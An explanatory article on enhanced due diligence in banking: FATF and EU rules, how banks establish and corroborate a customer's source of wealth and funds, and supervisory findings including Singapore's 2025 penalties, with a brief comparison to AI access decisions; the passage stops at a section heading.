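# Enhanced due diligence: source of wealth, senior approval and closer scrutiny, in banks and for AI access

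## What enhanced due diligence is and which of its measures are compulsory

Enhanced due diligence is the set of extra checks a bank makes when a customer or transaction poses a higher risk of money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can use it openly. These checks are added to customer due diligence, which a bank carries out on every customer. The bank may ask a higher-risk customer how they acquired their wealth, have a senior manager decide whether to accept them, and watch their account more closely afterwards.

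Governments require banks to do this work because a drug trafficker or a corrupt official can do little with a large sum until it enters the financial system. Insurers, estate agents, casinos and cryptocurrency firms have much the same duties, though banks remain the main case. An AI company faces a comparable decision when an organization asks for elevated AI access, which is permission to use a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the company withholds from the public because someone could misuse it. Banks have made decisions like this under detailed rules for decades.

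### The ordinary checks, and how they grow with risk

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. FATF adopted the current version, *The FATF Recommendations*, in 2012 and last amended it in June 2026. Countries give the Recommendations legal force by writing them into their own statutes, with some room to adapt them, and FATF assesses the result. Each Recommendation briefly states what countries should require, and many have an Interpretive Note that gives the detail and is also part of the standard. Under FATF's glossary, "should" means "must" when assessors judge whether a country complies.

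In the European Union, the main text will be Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which will bind banks directly from 10 July 2027. Until then, the EU works through directives, which each country turns into its own law. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) describes the result as 27 fragmented sets of rules, with gaps in supervision that criminals could exploit.

Customer due diligence has four parts under FATF's Recommendation 10:

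1. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity against reliable, independent documents or data.
2. It identifies the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company or other legal entity, and takes reasonable steps to verify that person's identity.
3. It learns the purpose and intended nature of the relationship.
4. For as long as the relationship lasts, it checks that the customer's transactions fit what it knows about them. Where necessary this includes the source of funds, meaning the origin of the particular money used in an account or transaction.

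The EU Regulation divides the same work into nine items and explicitly adds some requirements, such as checking customers against sanctions lists. A bank that cannot complete the ordinary checks must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and must consider reporting its suspicions to the authorities.

Banks apply these four steps to every customer, but the effort involved depends on the risk. Checking a salaried employee who opens a current account may take a few minutes, while checking a holding company with owners in three countries may take weeks. This is called the risk-based approach. Where the risk is low, the EU Regulation lets a bank apply simplified due diligence, for example by verifying identity up to 60 days after the relationship starts or by inferring the purpose of an account from the way the customer uses it. Where the risk is higher, the bank applies enhanced due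 diligence.

Some situations trigger enhanced due diligence automatically, while others depend on the bank's judgement. The EU Regulation names several automatic cases, including politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held a prominent public office) and customers from countries that the European Commission has designated as high-risk. Under the present directive, the Commission's country list includes Iran, Kenya, Monaco, Russia and Vietnam, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *List of high-risk countries and jurisdictions for money laundering and terrorism financing*, which summarises the changes that took effect in January 2026. For everyone else, the bank weighs risk factors listed in an annex to the Regulation, such as a business that takes a lot of cash, nominee shareholders, an ownership structure too complicated for what the company does, private banking, and payments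 from unknown third parties. The list is open-ended, and each item is evidence of *potentially* higher risk. For example, a coin-operated laundrette is a cash-intensive business, but the bank may still conclude that nothing about it is unusual.

### FATF's seven examples

What should the bank do once it has decided that a customer is higher-risk? FATF's answer is in paragraph 20 of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10, which gives seven examples of enhanced measures:

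- obtaining more information about the customer, such as their occupation and the volume of their assets, and updating the identification data more regularly;
- obtaining more information about the intended nature of the relationship;
- obtaining information on the customer's source of funds or source of wealth, the latter meaning how the customer came to own everything they own;
- obtaining information on the reasons for transactions, whether planned or already made;
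- obtaining senior management approval to start or continue the relationship;
- conducting enhanced monitoring, with more frequent controls and closer examination of selected patterns of transactions;
- requiring the customer to make the first payment from an account in their own name at a bank with similar due diligence standards.

The last item, having the opening deposit come from another properly supervised bank, helps because that bank has already checked the customer's identity and the transfer leaves a record. The measure takes little effort but adds only modest assurance, since the new bank is relying on checks it did not do.

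FATF includes this list for guidance only. In paragraph 14 of the note, it states that the examples in this part are "not mandatory elements of the FATF Standards". They may not be relevant in every circumstance, and FATF does not present them as complete.

The obligations in paragraph 20 are in the sentences before the list. Where the risk is higher, countries must require banks to conduct enhanced due diligence consistent with the risks identified, and in particular to increase the degree and nature of their monitoring. Banks must also examine, as far as reasonably possible, the background and purpose of complex or unusual transactions that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose.

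A bank is therefore in breach if it identifies a higher-risk customer and does nothing extra, but it may comply fully without asking about the customer's inheritance if it monitors the account more closely and asks hard questions about the purpose of the relationship. Of the listed measures, FATF makes only closer monitoring compulsory in every higher-risk case.

### Politically exposed persons: where the choice disappears

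FATF took a different approach to politically exposed persons. A minister or the head of a state company may be able to take bribes or divert public money on a very large scale, and may also have influence over the people who would investigate. Recommendation 12 therefore prescribes particular measures. When a customer or beneficial owner is a *foreign* politically exposed person, the bank must:

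- obtain senior management approval to start the relationship, or to continue it with an existing customer;
- take reasonable measures to establish both the source of wealth and the source of funds;
- conduct enhanced monitoring for as long as the relationship lasts.

It must also have a system for finding out whether a customer is such a person. The same rules cover family members and close associates.

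Recommendation 12 is stricter than paragraph 20 about where money comes from. Paragraph 20 lists obtaining *information* on source of funds *or* source of wealth as an optional example, while Recommendation 12 requires the bank to take reasonable measures to *establish* both. A bank could obtain information by putting a question on a form and filing the answer. Establishing something implies that the bank has reason to believe the answer, which is harder and raises the problem of what counts as proof.

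FATF gives banks more discretion over domestic officials and senior figures in international organizations. The bank must take reasonable measures to determine whether a customer holds such a position, but the three enhanced measures become compulsory only if the relationship is higher-risk. A domestic member of parliament with a salary and a mortgage, for example, need not go through the same process as a foreign oil minister.

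The EU Regulation drops that distinction. Article 42 requires banks to obtain senior management approval, take adequate measures to establish source of wealth and source of funds, and carry out enhanced monitoring for all politically exposed persons, foreign or domestic. These requirements also apply to one-off transactions. For at least 12 months after the person leaves office, and longer if the risk persists, the bank must apply "one or more" of the enhanced measures but may choose which.

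### The European list stays optional

Article 34(4) of the Regulation is the EU's counterpart to FATF's paragraph 20. It also lists seven measures, in almost the same words. The main additions are that questions about money and background extend to the beneficial owners, and that the bank checks whether the reasons given for transactions are consistent with the relationship. Banks *shall* apply enhanced due diligence measures proportionate to the higher risks they have identified, and those measures *may* include the seven listed.

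For most high-risk customers, the Regulation does not require banks to apply all seven measures, though people who deal with these rules commonly believe it does. Article 41 requires banks to apply at least these four to people seeking residence in an EU country in return for an investment (so-called golden visas): more information on the customer, information on the source of funds and source of wealth, senior management approval, and enhanced monitoring. Naming four would be pointless if all seven already applied to every higher-risk customer. The rule for former office-holders would also be redundant, as would Article 30, under which the Commission selects particular measures from the list for countries whose controls have weaknesses.

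The belief looks correct for one group, customers from countries with "significant strategic deficiencies" in their controls. Under Article 29, banks must apply the enhanced measures listed in Article 34(4) to these customers. The "may include" wording expressly excludes these cases, and Article 29, unlike Article 30, has no step at which anyone selects from the list, so the natural reading is that all seven measures apply.

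The belief is probably so widespread partly because compliance staff hear most about the cases with fixed requirements. A bank that has built a full procedure for foreign ministers and designated countries may also find it simpler to run every higher-risk customer through it. The bank is free to do that, but the rules don't require it. Suppose a bank rates a restaurant chain as higher-risk because most of its takings are in cash, and the worry is that someone is mixing criminal cash with the money from meals. The bank can check for this directly by comparing deposits with the number of tables and watching for weeks when they stop matching. A full history of how the founder's family acquired its house doesn't address that worry, and compiling it takes up staff time and may drive away an honest customer.

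Standard-setters have been moving away from blanket treatment. In February 2025, FATF amended Recommendation 1 and the notes to Recommendations 10 and 15 to support financial inclusion, meaning access to banking for people who might otherwise lack it. The changes put more emphasis on proportionality and require countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has taken a similar approach to the detailed rules that will accompany the Regulation. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) aim to let firms determine "the most effective and proportionate measures", but will not be binding until the Commission adopts them.

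### Measure by measure

The table shows whether each measure is compulsory. It leaves out customers from Article 29 countries, for whom all seven measures appear to be compulsory, and customers from Article 30 countries, for whom the Commission chooses the measures. "Investor-residence applicants" are the golden-visa customers covered by Article 41.

| Measure | When it is compulsory | When it is a choice |
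|---|---|---|
| More information on the customer and owners | EU: investor-residence applicants | Other higher-risk customers |
| More information on the intended relationship | No general case beyond the ordinary check on purpose | Higher-risk customers generally |
| Source of funds and source of wealth | FATF: foreign politically exposed persons, and domestic ones if the relationship is higher-risk. EU: all politically exposed persons; investor-residence applicants | Other higher-risk customers, with one exception for very wealthy clients (below) |
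| Reasons for transactions | FATF and EU: the bank must examine the purpose of complex or unusual transactions, whoever the customer is | Other transactions by higher-risk customers |
| Senior management approval | The same politically exposed persons as for source of wealth; EU: investor-residence applicants | Most other higher-risk customers |
| Enhanced monitoring | FATF: every higher-risk relationship. EU: politically exposed persons; investor-residence applicants | EU: other higher-risk customers, on the wording of Article 34(4) |
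| First payment from the customer's account at a comparable bank | No general case | Higher-risk customers generally |

Two entries need qualifying. Senior management approval is also compulsory when a bank opens a correspondent relationship, in which it handles payments for a foreign bank. The EU also has a rule for clients whom a bank has already rated as higher-risk. If the client has at least €50 million in total assets, excluding their private residence, and the bank handles at least €5 million of it through a personalised service, the bank must obtain additional information on the source of *funds* and guard against conflicts of interest between the client and its own managers or compliance staff. The rule does not require the bank to ask about the source of *wealth*, though it may still do so under Article 34(4).

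The two texts differ in the monitoring row. FATF requires closer monitoring of every higher-risk relationship, while Article 34(4) lists enhanced monitoring as a measure that banks may apply. The difference is probably small in practice, because the Regulation separately requires ongoing monitoring of every customer in proportion to risk. Banks must also update their information on higher-risk customers at least once a year, compared with once every five years for other customers. A bank that rated a customer as higher-risk but left its monitoring unchanged would struggle to defend that decision.

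Under Article 20, a bank must be able to demonstrate to its supervisor, at any time, that its measures are appropriate to the risks it has identified. Under Article 21, it must keep records of its decisions and the reasons for them. A bank that decides not to ask about a higher-risk customer's source of wealth should therefore be able to produce a note, written when it made the decision, explaining which risk it saw and why other measures dealt with it.

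## Source of funds and source of wealth: what a bank must establish and how

When a bank asks where a higher-risk customer's money came from, it is asking about both the source of the funds and the source of the customer's wealth. Suppose a customer deposits €600,000 from the sale of a flat. The contract of sale and a transfer from the lawyer who handled the sale establish the source of funds, but they don't show how she could afford the flat. If she bought it with a mortgage on a doctor's salary, the bank has little more to ask. If she bought it outright at 24 and has never had a job, the bank still doesn't know whether the money was earned honestly.

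The source of wealth matters here because buying and reselling property is itself a way to launder money. If an official buys a flat with bribes and sells it five years later, the buyer is real and every document about the deposit is genuine, including the contract and the record of the law firm's payment. The bank can trace the money to the bribes only by asking how he could afford the flat.

A customer's source of wealth can also be clear when the source of funds is not. If an unknown company abroad sends the money for a famous footballer's new account, the bank still needs to find out who owns the company and why it is paying.

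Much of the practical guidance comes from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks such as HSBC and JPMorgan Chase. Its *Source of Wealth and Source of Funds FAQs*, first issued in August 2020, are mainly for private banks and wealth managers. They describe source of wealth as the activities that produced most of a customer's net worth. Source of funds covers the origin of what the customer deposits and how it arrives: the amount, the method of transfer, the sender, and the bank and country it came from.

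In another example from the FAQs, a customer says that his wealth comes from salary, shares and property, and he deposits the proceeds of a property sale. A land registry search proves that he owned the property and that it rose in price, which supports his account of his wealth. The payment from his lawyer's account supports the source of funds. The registry search explains only the gain, so his salary and shares still have to account for the purchase price.

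### From the customer's story to a decision

ACIP, a Singapore industry partnership against money laundering, gives more detailed advice in *Best Practices on Source of Wealth Due Diligence* (2025). The paper isn't law, but it includes case studies, which most guidance lacks. A bank following ACIP and Wolfsberg would proceed roughly as follows.

The bank first takes the customer's account of how they became wealthy, including an estimate of their total wealth. Without a total, the bank has nothing to compare the explanations with. The total should cover everything the customer owns, even if they bring only a small part of it to the bank.

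The bank then breaks the customer's story into the events that produced the wealth. "I made my money in property" is too vague to check, but "I bought a warehouse in 2009 for €800,000 and sold it in 2017 for €2.1 million" gives the bank dates, amounts and specific transactions to check.

Next, the bank tests whether each event is plausible, which often takes only arithmetic. One of ACIP's cases concerns a pharmaceutical executive who puts his net worth at about $20 million. His employer's annual reports show that he earned around $500,000 a year over the past five years, and he probably earned less before that. Twenty years at his current pay would come to $10 million before tax and living costs, so his salary accounts for less than half of his wealth. When the bank asks again, he explains that his wife's family is wealthy and that his father-in-law gave the couple several properties.

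Bank staff can also make poor assumptions. ACIP warns against projecting today's income back over 20 years, or assuming that a company was always as profitable as it is now. A maker of surgical masks, for example, may have earned unusually high profits only during a pandemic. Claims that wealth came from investments are especially hard to test, because anyone can look up which shares rose and say they bought them early.

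Beyond judging plausibility, the bank needs to corroborate the most important parts of the customer's explanation, which means checking them against evidence the customer did not write. A bank can't corroborate 30 years of share trades one by one, so it has to choose what to check. The Wolfsberg Group expects banks to corroborate at least the main sources that make up all or most of the customer's wealth.

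ACIP adds that an event can be material either because it accounts for a large share of the wealth or because the rest of the wealth depended on it. A customer might, for example, have built a €10 million business with €100,000 from an uncle. The uncle's money is only 1% of the total, but the business would not exist without it. If the uncle was a drug trafficker, the bank has a serious problem that a simple percentage threshold would have missed.

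Gifts and inheritances come from someone else's wealth. For the pharmaceutical executive, ACIP expects the bank to understand how the father-in-law became rich, and to corroborate the gifts as thoroughly as if they were the couple's only wealth. The bank could in principle also trace the wealth of the father-in-law's parents and earlier generations, but at some point there are no more documents to check. For old family money, Wolfsberg advises banks to judge whether the story is plausible and try to corroborate its key milestones.

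ACIP gives the example of a widow who inherited $2 million from her husband, a senior banker, 20 years ago and can produce only his death certificate. The bank can look for public evidence that he held the job and compare the inheritance with typical pay for it. It can also check what she has done with the money since. If she invested it, later statements may support her story.

The bank should record what remains unexplained and what it did to find out. Wolfsberg accepts that gaps in the chronology are common, but treats significant gaps and material inconsistencies as reasons to investigate further. Someone at the bank then decides whether the whole account is believable and whether the bank can accept what remains unexplained. The file should allow an independent reviewer to follow that decision, so the bank has to compare the documents with the customer's account, not just collect them.

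### Strong and weak evidence

Evidence is strong when it comes from someone who is independent of the customer, was in a position to know, and would face consequences for getting it wrong. The table lists types of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest, though the strength of a document depends much on the country and on who issued it.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
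| Tax assessments and filed returns | Income declared year by year | Whether the business behind the income was real |
| Audited accounts | A company's profits and dividends | Who really owns the shares; how careful the auditor was |
| Contract of sale with a matching bank receipt | That a sale took place, and at what price | Whether the price made sense; how the seller acquired the asset |
| Land register | Ownership, dates and often the price | How the owner paid |
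| Probate papers or a deed of gift | That wealth passed to the customer | How the giver acquired it |
| Pay slips and employers' letters | Salary for a given period | Whether they are genuine, and whether the employer is independent |
| Salary surveys and industry averages | Whether a claimed figure is believable | Whether this customer earned it |
| Press reports without named sources | Leads worth following | Whether the figure came from the customer |
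| The customer's own statement | What the bank needs to check | Whether any of it is true |

Even the evidence in the top rows has weaknesses. A tax return is the customer's own statement, although the tax authority can punish a false one. An assessment issued by the authority is stronger evidence. But a launderer may willingly pay tax on invented restaurant takings because the tax record makes the money look legitimate.

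A contract alone is also weaker evidence than it looks. In one of ACIP's cases, a customer produced an agreement for the sale of his 30% stake in a technology business for $30 million, but nothing supported the price. He had also given the bank a certificate renouncing his citizenship, yet the agreement still used his old national identity number. ACIP suggests checking the company register, obtaining several years of audited accounts and visiting the business. In another case, a customer claimed to have sold a company and its associated assets, represented by eight email domains, for $69 million. The lawyer's signature was inconsistent, and the document lacked the law firm's logo.

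A document on company letterhead may still come from someone close to the customer. ACIP describes a 32-year-old managing director with a high salary and an employment letter to support it. A public search showed that his father owned both his current and previous employers, so a letter from either company was little better than a letter from the family. The natural next steps are to obtain his tax documents and find out whether the companies do real business.

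Industry averages are useful for testing whether a customer's explanation is plausible. However, a survey showing that finance directors in a certain country earn €300,000 doesn't establish that the customer was one. ACIP therefore warns banks not to mistake benchmarks for corroboration. The bank must first establish that the customer had the job or owned the company.

Press coverage varies in reliability more than any other kind of evidence. Wolfsberg advises banks to judge a publication by its reputation and quality, and to avoid sources with no editorial process. A financial newspaper's report of a company sale that names the buyer and the price may be good evidence, but a magazine profile that calls someone a "self-made millionaire" may repeat what their publicist told the writer.

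ACIP also lets banks draw on what the relationship manager, the employee who looks after the client, has learned, provided the manager has known the client for a reasonable time. This can help when old papers are missing. But the manager may have a commercial interest in keeping the client, so this knowledge is better used to supplement outside evidence than to replace it.

A customer can prove control of a private cryptocurrency wallet by logging in while bank staff watch or by making a small test payment, but neither shows where the coins came from. ACIP recommends establishing their origin through trading records, evidence of conversions to and from ordinary money, and screening of the wallet's transaction history for links to crime.

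### What the law requires the bank to believe

The laws leave much of this to judgement. FATF asks for "reasonable measures" on politically exposed persons, while the EU Regulation and regulation 35 of the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require "adequate" ones. The UK rule covers the source of wealth and source of funds "involved in" the proposed relationship or transactions, so there is some room to argue about how much of a customer's other wealth the bank must examine.

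The US private banking rule, 31 CFR 1010.620, is narrower on its face. It covers certain accounts of at least $1 million for non-US persons. It requires a due diligence programme designed to ensure that the bank takes reasonable steps to ascertain the source of funds, but doesn't mention source of wealth. For senior foreign political figures, however, it requires enhanced scrutiny designed to detect the proceeds of foreign corruption. A bank would struggle to detect these by looking only at deposits, so American banks have good reason to ask about wealth as well.

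In the EU, AMLA has the job of filling in the detail. It put a first version out for comment on 9 February 2026 in its *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). The relevant provision was Article 27, *Additional information on the source of funds, and source of wealth* (2026). Under it, a bank would have to obtain information that satisfies it that the source of funds or source of wealth is derived from lawful activities. That information "may include one or more" of the items on a list:

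- tax declarations, recent pay slips and other proof of income;
- audited accounts, investment documents and loan agreements;
- deeds or land registry extracts;
- documents on inheritances, gifts and legal settlements;
- contracts of sale or written confirmation of a sale;
- reliable asset registers or other public registers;
- authentic information from reputable media or commercial providers;
- other independent and reliable information that provides a high degree of reassurance.

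The article applied whenever a bank used the source-of-wealth measure in Article 34(4). It did not rank the evidence, and it listed newspaper articles alongside audited balance sheets. The requirement that the bank be satisfied limits which evidence it can rely on. A single pay slip, though listed, could hardly satisfy a bank about the source of a €20 million fortune.

The draft required the bank to obtain information on source of funds *and* source of wealth, but to be satisfied that source of funds *or* source of wealth was lawful. Read literally, this wording would let a bank stop once it was satisfied about the sale of the flat. AMLA probably did not intend this, and the Regulation separately requires banks to establish both for politically exposed persons.

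The test is also more demanding than the ones some banks set themselves. Standard Chartered's *Fighting Financial Crime Deep Dive Source of Wealth and Source of Funds* describes the aim as a reasonable belief that the wealth and the deposit do not come from crime. The two tests usually lead to the same result, but they can differ when money is unexplained. A bank may reasonably believe that an old, undocumented sum isn't criminal but lack the evidence to be satisfied that it is lawful.

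AMLA completed its final draft on 30 September 2026, after receiving 325 responses. According to the final report, the standard specifies the information banks must collect for enhanced due diligence and still gives them options to choose from. AMLA built on earlier work by the European Banking Authority and aimed to change that text only where it saw good reason. It also refined its February draft after the consultation. Banks preparing their procedures should therefore take the requirements on source of wealth from the September text and treat Article 27 as a guide to AMLA's thinking.

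AMLA announced on 1 October that it had submitted the final draft of the standard, which Article 28 of the Regulation had required by 10 July. The Commission had not yet adopted the standard at that point. AMLA proposes that it apply six months after it enters into force, so it would have to enter into force by about 10 January 2027 to apply when the Regulation does, on 10 July 2027.

The European Banking Federation, the banks' main trade body, objected to several provisions related to this one. Its *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) called for deleting a passage on collecting information about a customer's own clients, contracts and business partners, because the federation feared that supervisors would expect banks to investigate those clients and partners too. The federation also considered one year too short to bring the files of existing high-risk customers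 up to the new standard.

The federation also wants AMLA to accept that one unavailable piece of information should not prevent a business relationship if the bank can manage the overall risk by other means. This is sensible when the customer is a widow whose husband's bank destroyed its records years ago. It is less persuasive when the missing document is the only evidence for most of a fortune, because monitoring an account won't reveal how its owner became rich.

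### An invented example: €20 million declared, €16.5 million supported

In an invented example, a customer founded an engineering company, sold it six years ago and now wants a private bank to manage some of her money. She declares total wealth of €20 million. The bank rates her as higher-risk and goes through her explanation of where that wealth came from.

| Source | Amount supported | Evidence |
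|---|---|---|
| Sale of her company, after tax | €9.0m | Contract, audited accounts, tax assessment, record of payment |
| Saved salary | €1.5m | Tax assessments and bank statements |
| Inheritance | €2.0m | Probate papers |
| Investment growth | €4.0m | Portfolio statements |
| **Total supported** | **€16.5m** | |
| **Unexplained** | **€3.5m** | |

The gap of €3.5 million is 17.5% of her declared wealth. The Wolfsberg Group sets no percentage at which a gap becomes unacceptable, and neither did AMLA's February draft. Wolfsberg also says the purpose is not to verify someone's exact net worth. The bank has good evidence for more than four-fifths of the total, including the event that made her rich. But the gap equals her saved salary and inheritance combined, which is too large to treat as a rounding error.

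The bank should first look for an ordinary explanation. She may have listed a house at its full value and forgotten to subtract a €3.5 million mortgage. Her net worth would then be €16.5 million, and a loan agreement would account for the difference. She may also have overvalued her paintings, in which case an independent valuation would reduce the total she needs to explain.

Suppose she says instead that her investments grew more than the bank calculated. The company sale, salary and inheritance come to €12.5 million. If she had invested all of it six years ago and withdrawn nothing, growth of €4 million would mean a return of about 4.7% a year. To reach €20 million, she would have needed about 8.1%. That is possible, but the bank can check it against the portfolio statements it holds. ACIP describes a customer who claimed an annual return of 8% over ten years, but whose bank statement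 showed that the money had not been invested.

If the bank still cannot explain the €3.5 million, when she acquired it and how she used it matter more than the amount. If she acquired it recently, through several small property deals with incomplete records, the evidence for the other €16.5 million is unaffected. But if she had it before she founded the company and used it as starting capital, the €9 million from the sale and much of the investment growth came from money whose origin the bank has not established.

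If she deposits €5 million that the bank can trace to the sale of the company, the source of funds is clear. The immediate risk is also lower, since the unexplained money may never enter the account. The bank still can't ignore the gap, because she may add to the account later and because a false story about one part of her wealth would cast doubt on the rest.

When evidence falls short of a bank's own standards, Wolfsberg says the bank may refuse the customer, raise the risk rating, restrict the products or the account, monitor transactions more closely, or end an existing relationship. Here, the bank could combine some of these measures by accepting only the traceable €5 million, requiring her to explain any later deposit above a set amount before it arrives, and checking the account more often.

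That would be a reasonable outcome if she has answered questions consistently, the missing money came late and nothing else about her is troubling. The file should record what the bank asked for, why the evidence was unavailable, and why the bank was comfortable without it. Refusal would be better if the €3.5 million was her starting capital and she won't discuss it, or if her explanation changes whenever the bank checks it. The bank should be much slower to accept the gap if she is a former minister, because it would then have a legal duty to establish her source of wealth, and €3.5 million is a plausible size for a bribe.

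### When the customer is a company

A trading company's wealth normally comes from its business, so the bank begins with the accounts. It compares the company's net assets with its revenue and profits over the years and asks who provided the original capital. Loans from related companies need particular attention because they can bring in money unrelated to sales. ACIP recommends audited accounts and searches of public registers. If the company has no audited accounts, the bank should ask why. Being newly founded is a good reason, but a company that has reported large profits for ten years may not have one.

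ACIP proposes two levels of work for companies that a bank has rated high-risk. At the basic level, the bank examines the company's own finances and initial funding. At the full level, it also establishes and corroborates the beneficial owners' wealth. The basic level may be enough for a company listed on a properly regulated stock exchange, a supervised financial institution, or a state-owned company from a country that isn't high-risk.

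ACIP also allows the basic level for an operating company whose beneficial owners are not politically exposed persons. This exemption is broad, since many criminals are not politically exposed. ACIP partly compensates by telling banks to move to the full level if the basic checks raise concerns, but this works only if staff do those checks well enough to notice a problem.

A company's accounts help much less if the company exists only to hold someone's investments. Suppose the engineer in the example puts her €20 million into a new holding company, which then applies for the account. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company has €20 million in assets and that its owner contributed all of it. The bank would still know nothing about the missing €3.5 million, so it has to ask her the same questions as before. AMLA's February draft covered the beneficial owner's wealth as well as the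 customer's, and Wolfsberg likewise directs banks to the material owners of personal investment vehicles.

An investment fund may have thousands of owners, and a bank can't investigate how each of them became wealthy. Under ACIP's approach, the basic level may be enough if a properly supervised firm, such as the fund manager or administrator, is responsible for checking the investors. Otherwise, the bank itself may need to examine the owners' wealth. A charity or club may have no beneficial owner who contributes money, and ACIP accepts that source-of-wealth checks may not apply to it. Trustees control a charity's money, but their own wealth doesn't explain where that money came from.

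## How well source-of-wealth checks have worked

Supervisors who review banks' files have repeatedly found that staff asked about a customer's wealth and recorded the answer but did little to check it. In the UK, for example, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's bank regulator, reported weaknesses in 2001 in how banks had handled accounts linked to Sani Abacha, Nigeria's former military leader. Ten years later it again reviewed how banks handled high-risk customers and found several of the same weaknesses.

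### What supervisors found in the files

The later review, the FSA's *Banks' management of high money-laundering risk situations* (2011), covered 27 banking groups, including eight major banks. FSA staff made 35 visits from May 2010, interviewed the people responsible for high-risk customers and read a sample of those customers' files. The FSA chose banks whose products and customers exposed them to money laundering, and none because of existing doubts about their controls, so the results, unlike a list of fined banks, describe ordinary practice in a risky part of banking.

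About three quarters of the banks failed to take adequate measures to establish where high-risk customers' wealth and deposits came from. Nearly three quarters did nothing to verify the information they had. These fractions count banks, so they don't show what share of customer files was poor. The FSA referred two banks to its enforcement division. After FSA staff visited the private bank Coutts in October 2010 and found serious failings with high-risk customers, the FSA fined it £8.75 million in 2012, as the law firm RPC explains in *FSA delivers on AML promise* (2012).

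The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), read a smaller set of files, 40 from five firms, for its review *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024). Thirty were on UK politically exposed persons or their relatives and associates, and 10 were on foreign ones. Parliament had asked for the review because its members complained of excessive checks, but FCA staff also looked for checks that were too weak. At one firm, checks on two high-risk customers were insufficient because staff had searched only internal systems and never contacted the customer. At another, four of the eight files lacked adequate evidence about the source of wealth and funds.

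Standards may well have improved between the 2011 and 2024 reviews, but their figures can't establish it. The 2011 figure of three quarters is a share of banks, while the 2024 figure of six weak files out of 40 is a share of files. Two of the five firms reviewed in 2024 had weak files. The reviews also covered different customers. The FSA had sought out banks with risky international business, while most of the 2024 files concerned British public figures, for whom light checks are often enough.

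Newer reviews reached similar findings, with less detail on wealth. In 2025 the FCA examined ordinary and enhanced due diligence at several types of firm for *Firms' customer due diligence processes and controls*. Its staff used a questionnaire, written policies, customer files and interviews, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on customer due diligence* (2026). One poor practice, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings in relation to firms' customer due diligence processes* (2026), was a policy that never explained which extra measures enhanced due diligence involves. An employee following such a policy has to guess whether a customer's word about an inheritance is enough.

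For *Asset management and alternative firms' financial crime controls* (2026), the FCA engaged with 242 firms that manage investments and found that 10% did not verify high-risk customers' source of wealth. That figure is probably a minimum, because firms reported it themselves in a questionnaire, and a firm that files a pay slip without reading it would truthfully answer that it has a verification process.

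In Jersey, an offshore centre with many trusts and holding companies, the *2025 financial crime examinations feedback* (2026) from the regulator, the JFSC, reports that in "multiple instances" firms had obtained inadequate information about source of wealth. Firms also often failed to take reasonable steps to corroborate it. The JFSC gives no count, and its examinations cover more than banks. It says firms increasingly have the basic framework in place but struggle to apply it.

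The largest recent set of files comes from English and Welsh solicitors, who have similar duties. Legal Futures' *From templates to culture change* reports that the solicitors' regulator engaged with 19 law firms and reviewed more than 5,800 files from 2024 and 2025. According to the AMLP Forum, which follows money-laundering compliance, 11% of files had no source-of-funds check, 18% showed inadequate scrutiny, and in 8% the evidence did not match the firm's own ledger. Banks' source-of-wealth files could be worse, because solicitors mostly check the money for one transaction, which is easier than explaining how a client became wealthy.

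### The Singapore case

On 15 August 2023, Singapore police began investigating a S$3 billion money laundering case. They arrested ten foreign nationals, whom the courts later convicted, according to the compliance firm Waystone's *MAS Reminder* (2025). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, then had to work out how people linked to the case had become customers of well-known banks.

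MAS examined the firms between early 2023 and early 2025 and announced the outcome on 4 July 2025. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Takes Regulatory Actions Against 9 Financial Institutions* (2025) reproduces its statement in full. Nine institutions paid a total of S$27.45 million in composition penalties, which settle an offence without prosecution. The only failing all nine shared was not properly establishing or corroborating source of wealth.

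| Institution | Penalty | Other failings MAS found |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, Singapore branch | S$5.8m | Risk ratings; reviewing flagged transactions |
| United Overseas Bank (UOB) | S$5.6m | Reviewing flagged transactions; follow-up after reporting a customer |
| UBS, Singapore branch | S$3.0m | Reviewing flagged transactions |
| UOB Kay Hian (investment firm) | S$2.85m | Risk ratings; reviewing flagged transactions; follow-up after reporting a customer |
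| Citibank (two entities) | S$2.6m | Risk ratings; reviewing flagged transactions |
| Julius Baer, Singapore branch | S$2.4m | Risk ratings; reviewing flagged transactions |
| Blue Ocean Invest (investment firm) | S$2.4m | Risk ratings |
| Trident Trust (trust company) | S$1.8m | Reviewing flagged transactions |
| LGT Bank | S$1.0m | Reviewing flagged transactions |

MAS based each penalty on how much business the institution had with the people under investigation, how many rules it had broken and how weak its controls were. The law allows a fine of up to S$1 million per breach, so the larger penalties must cover several breaches.

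According to MAS's statement, all nine institutions either missed significant discrepancies and warning signs in the information and documents about customers' wealth or failed to follow them up adequately. In some cases, nobody had corroborated significant parts of a customer's explanation. The statement does not describe the explanations themselves.

The first failure is more troubling than the second because the institutions already held information that should have made them doubt the customer. MAS gives no examples, but a bank can find some discrepancies in its own files, as in ACIP's example of a sale contract that bore an identity number the seller had given up.

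Most of the institutions had policies and controls, and MAS attributes the breaches to poor or inconsistent use of them. Two of the smaller firms also had weak policies. Blue Ocean Invest had grown quickly in the three years since its founding, and its senior managers had not developed adequate policies for corroborating customers' source of wealth. Trident Trust's policies gave staff too little practical guidance on how to establish it.

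MAS also acted against 18 individuals. It banned four people at Blue Ocean Invest from the industry for three to six years, with the longest ban for the chief executive. It publicly reprimanded three senior managers at Trident Trust and two former team heads at UOB, and privately reprimanded nine relationship managers and supervisors. It had reviewed more employees than these and found no evidence of significant lapses by most of them, so many of the staff involved had apparently done roughly what their employers expected.

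### Two cases outside the Singapore investigation

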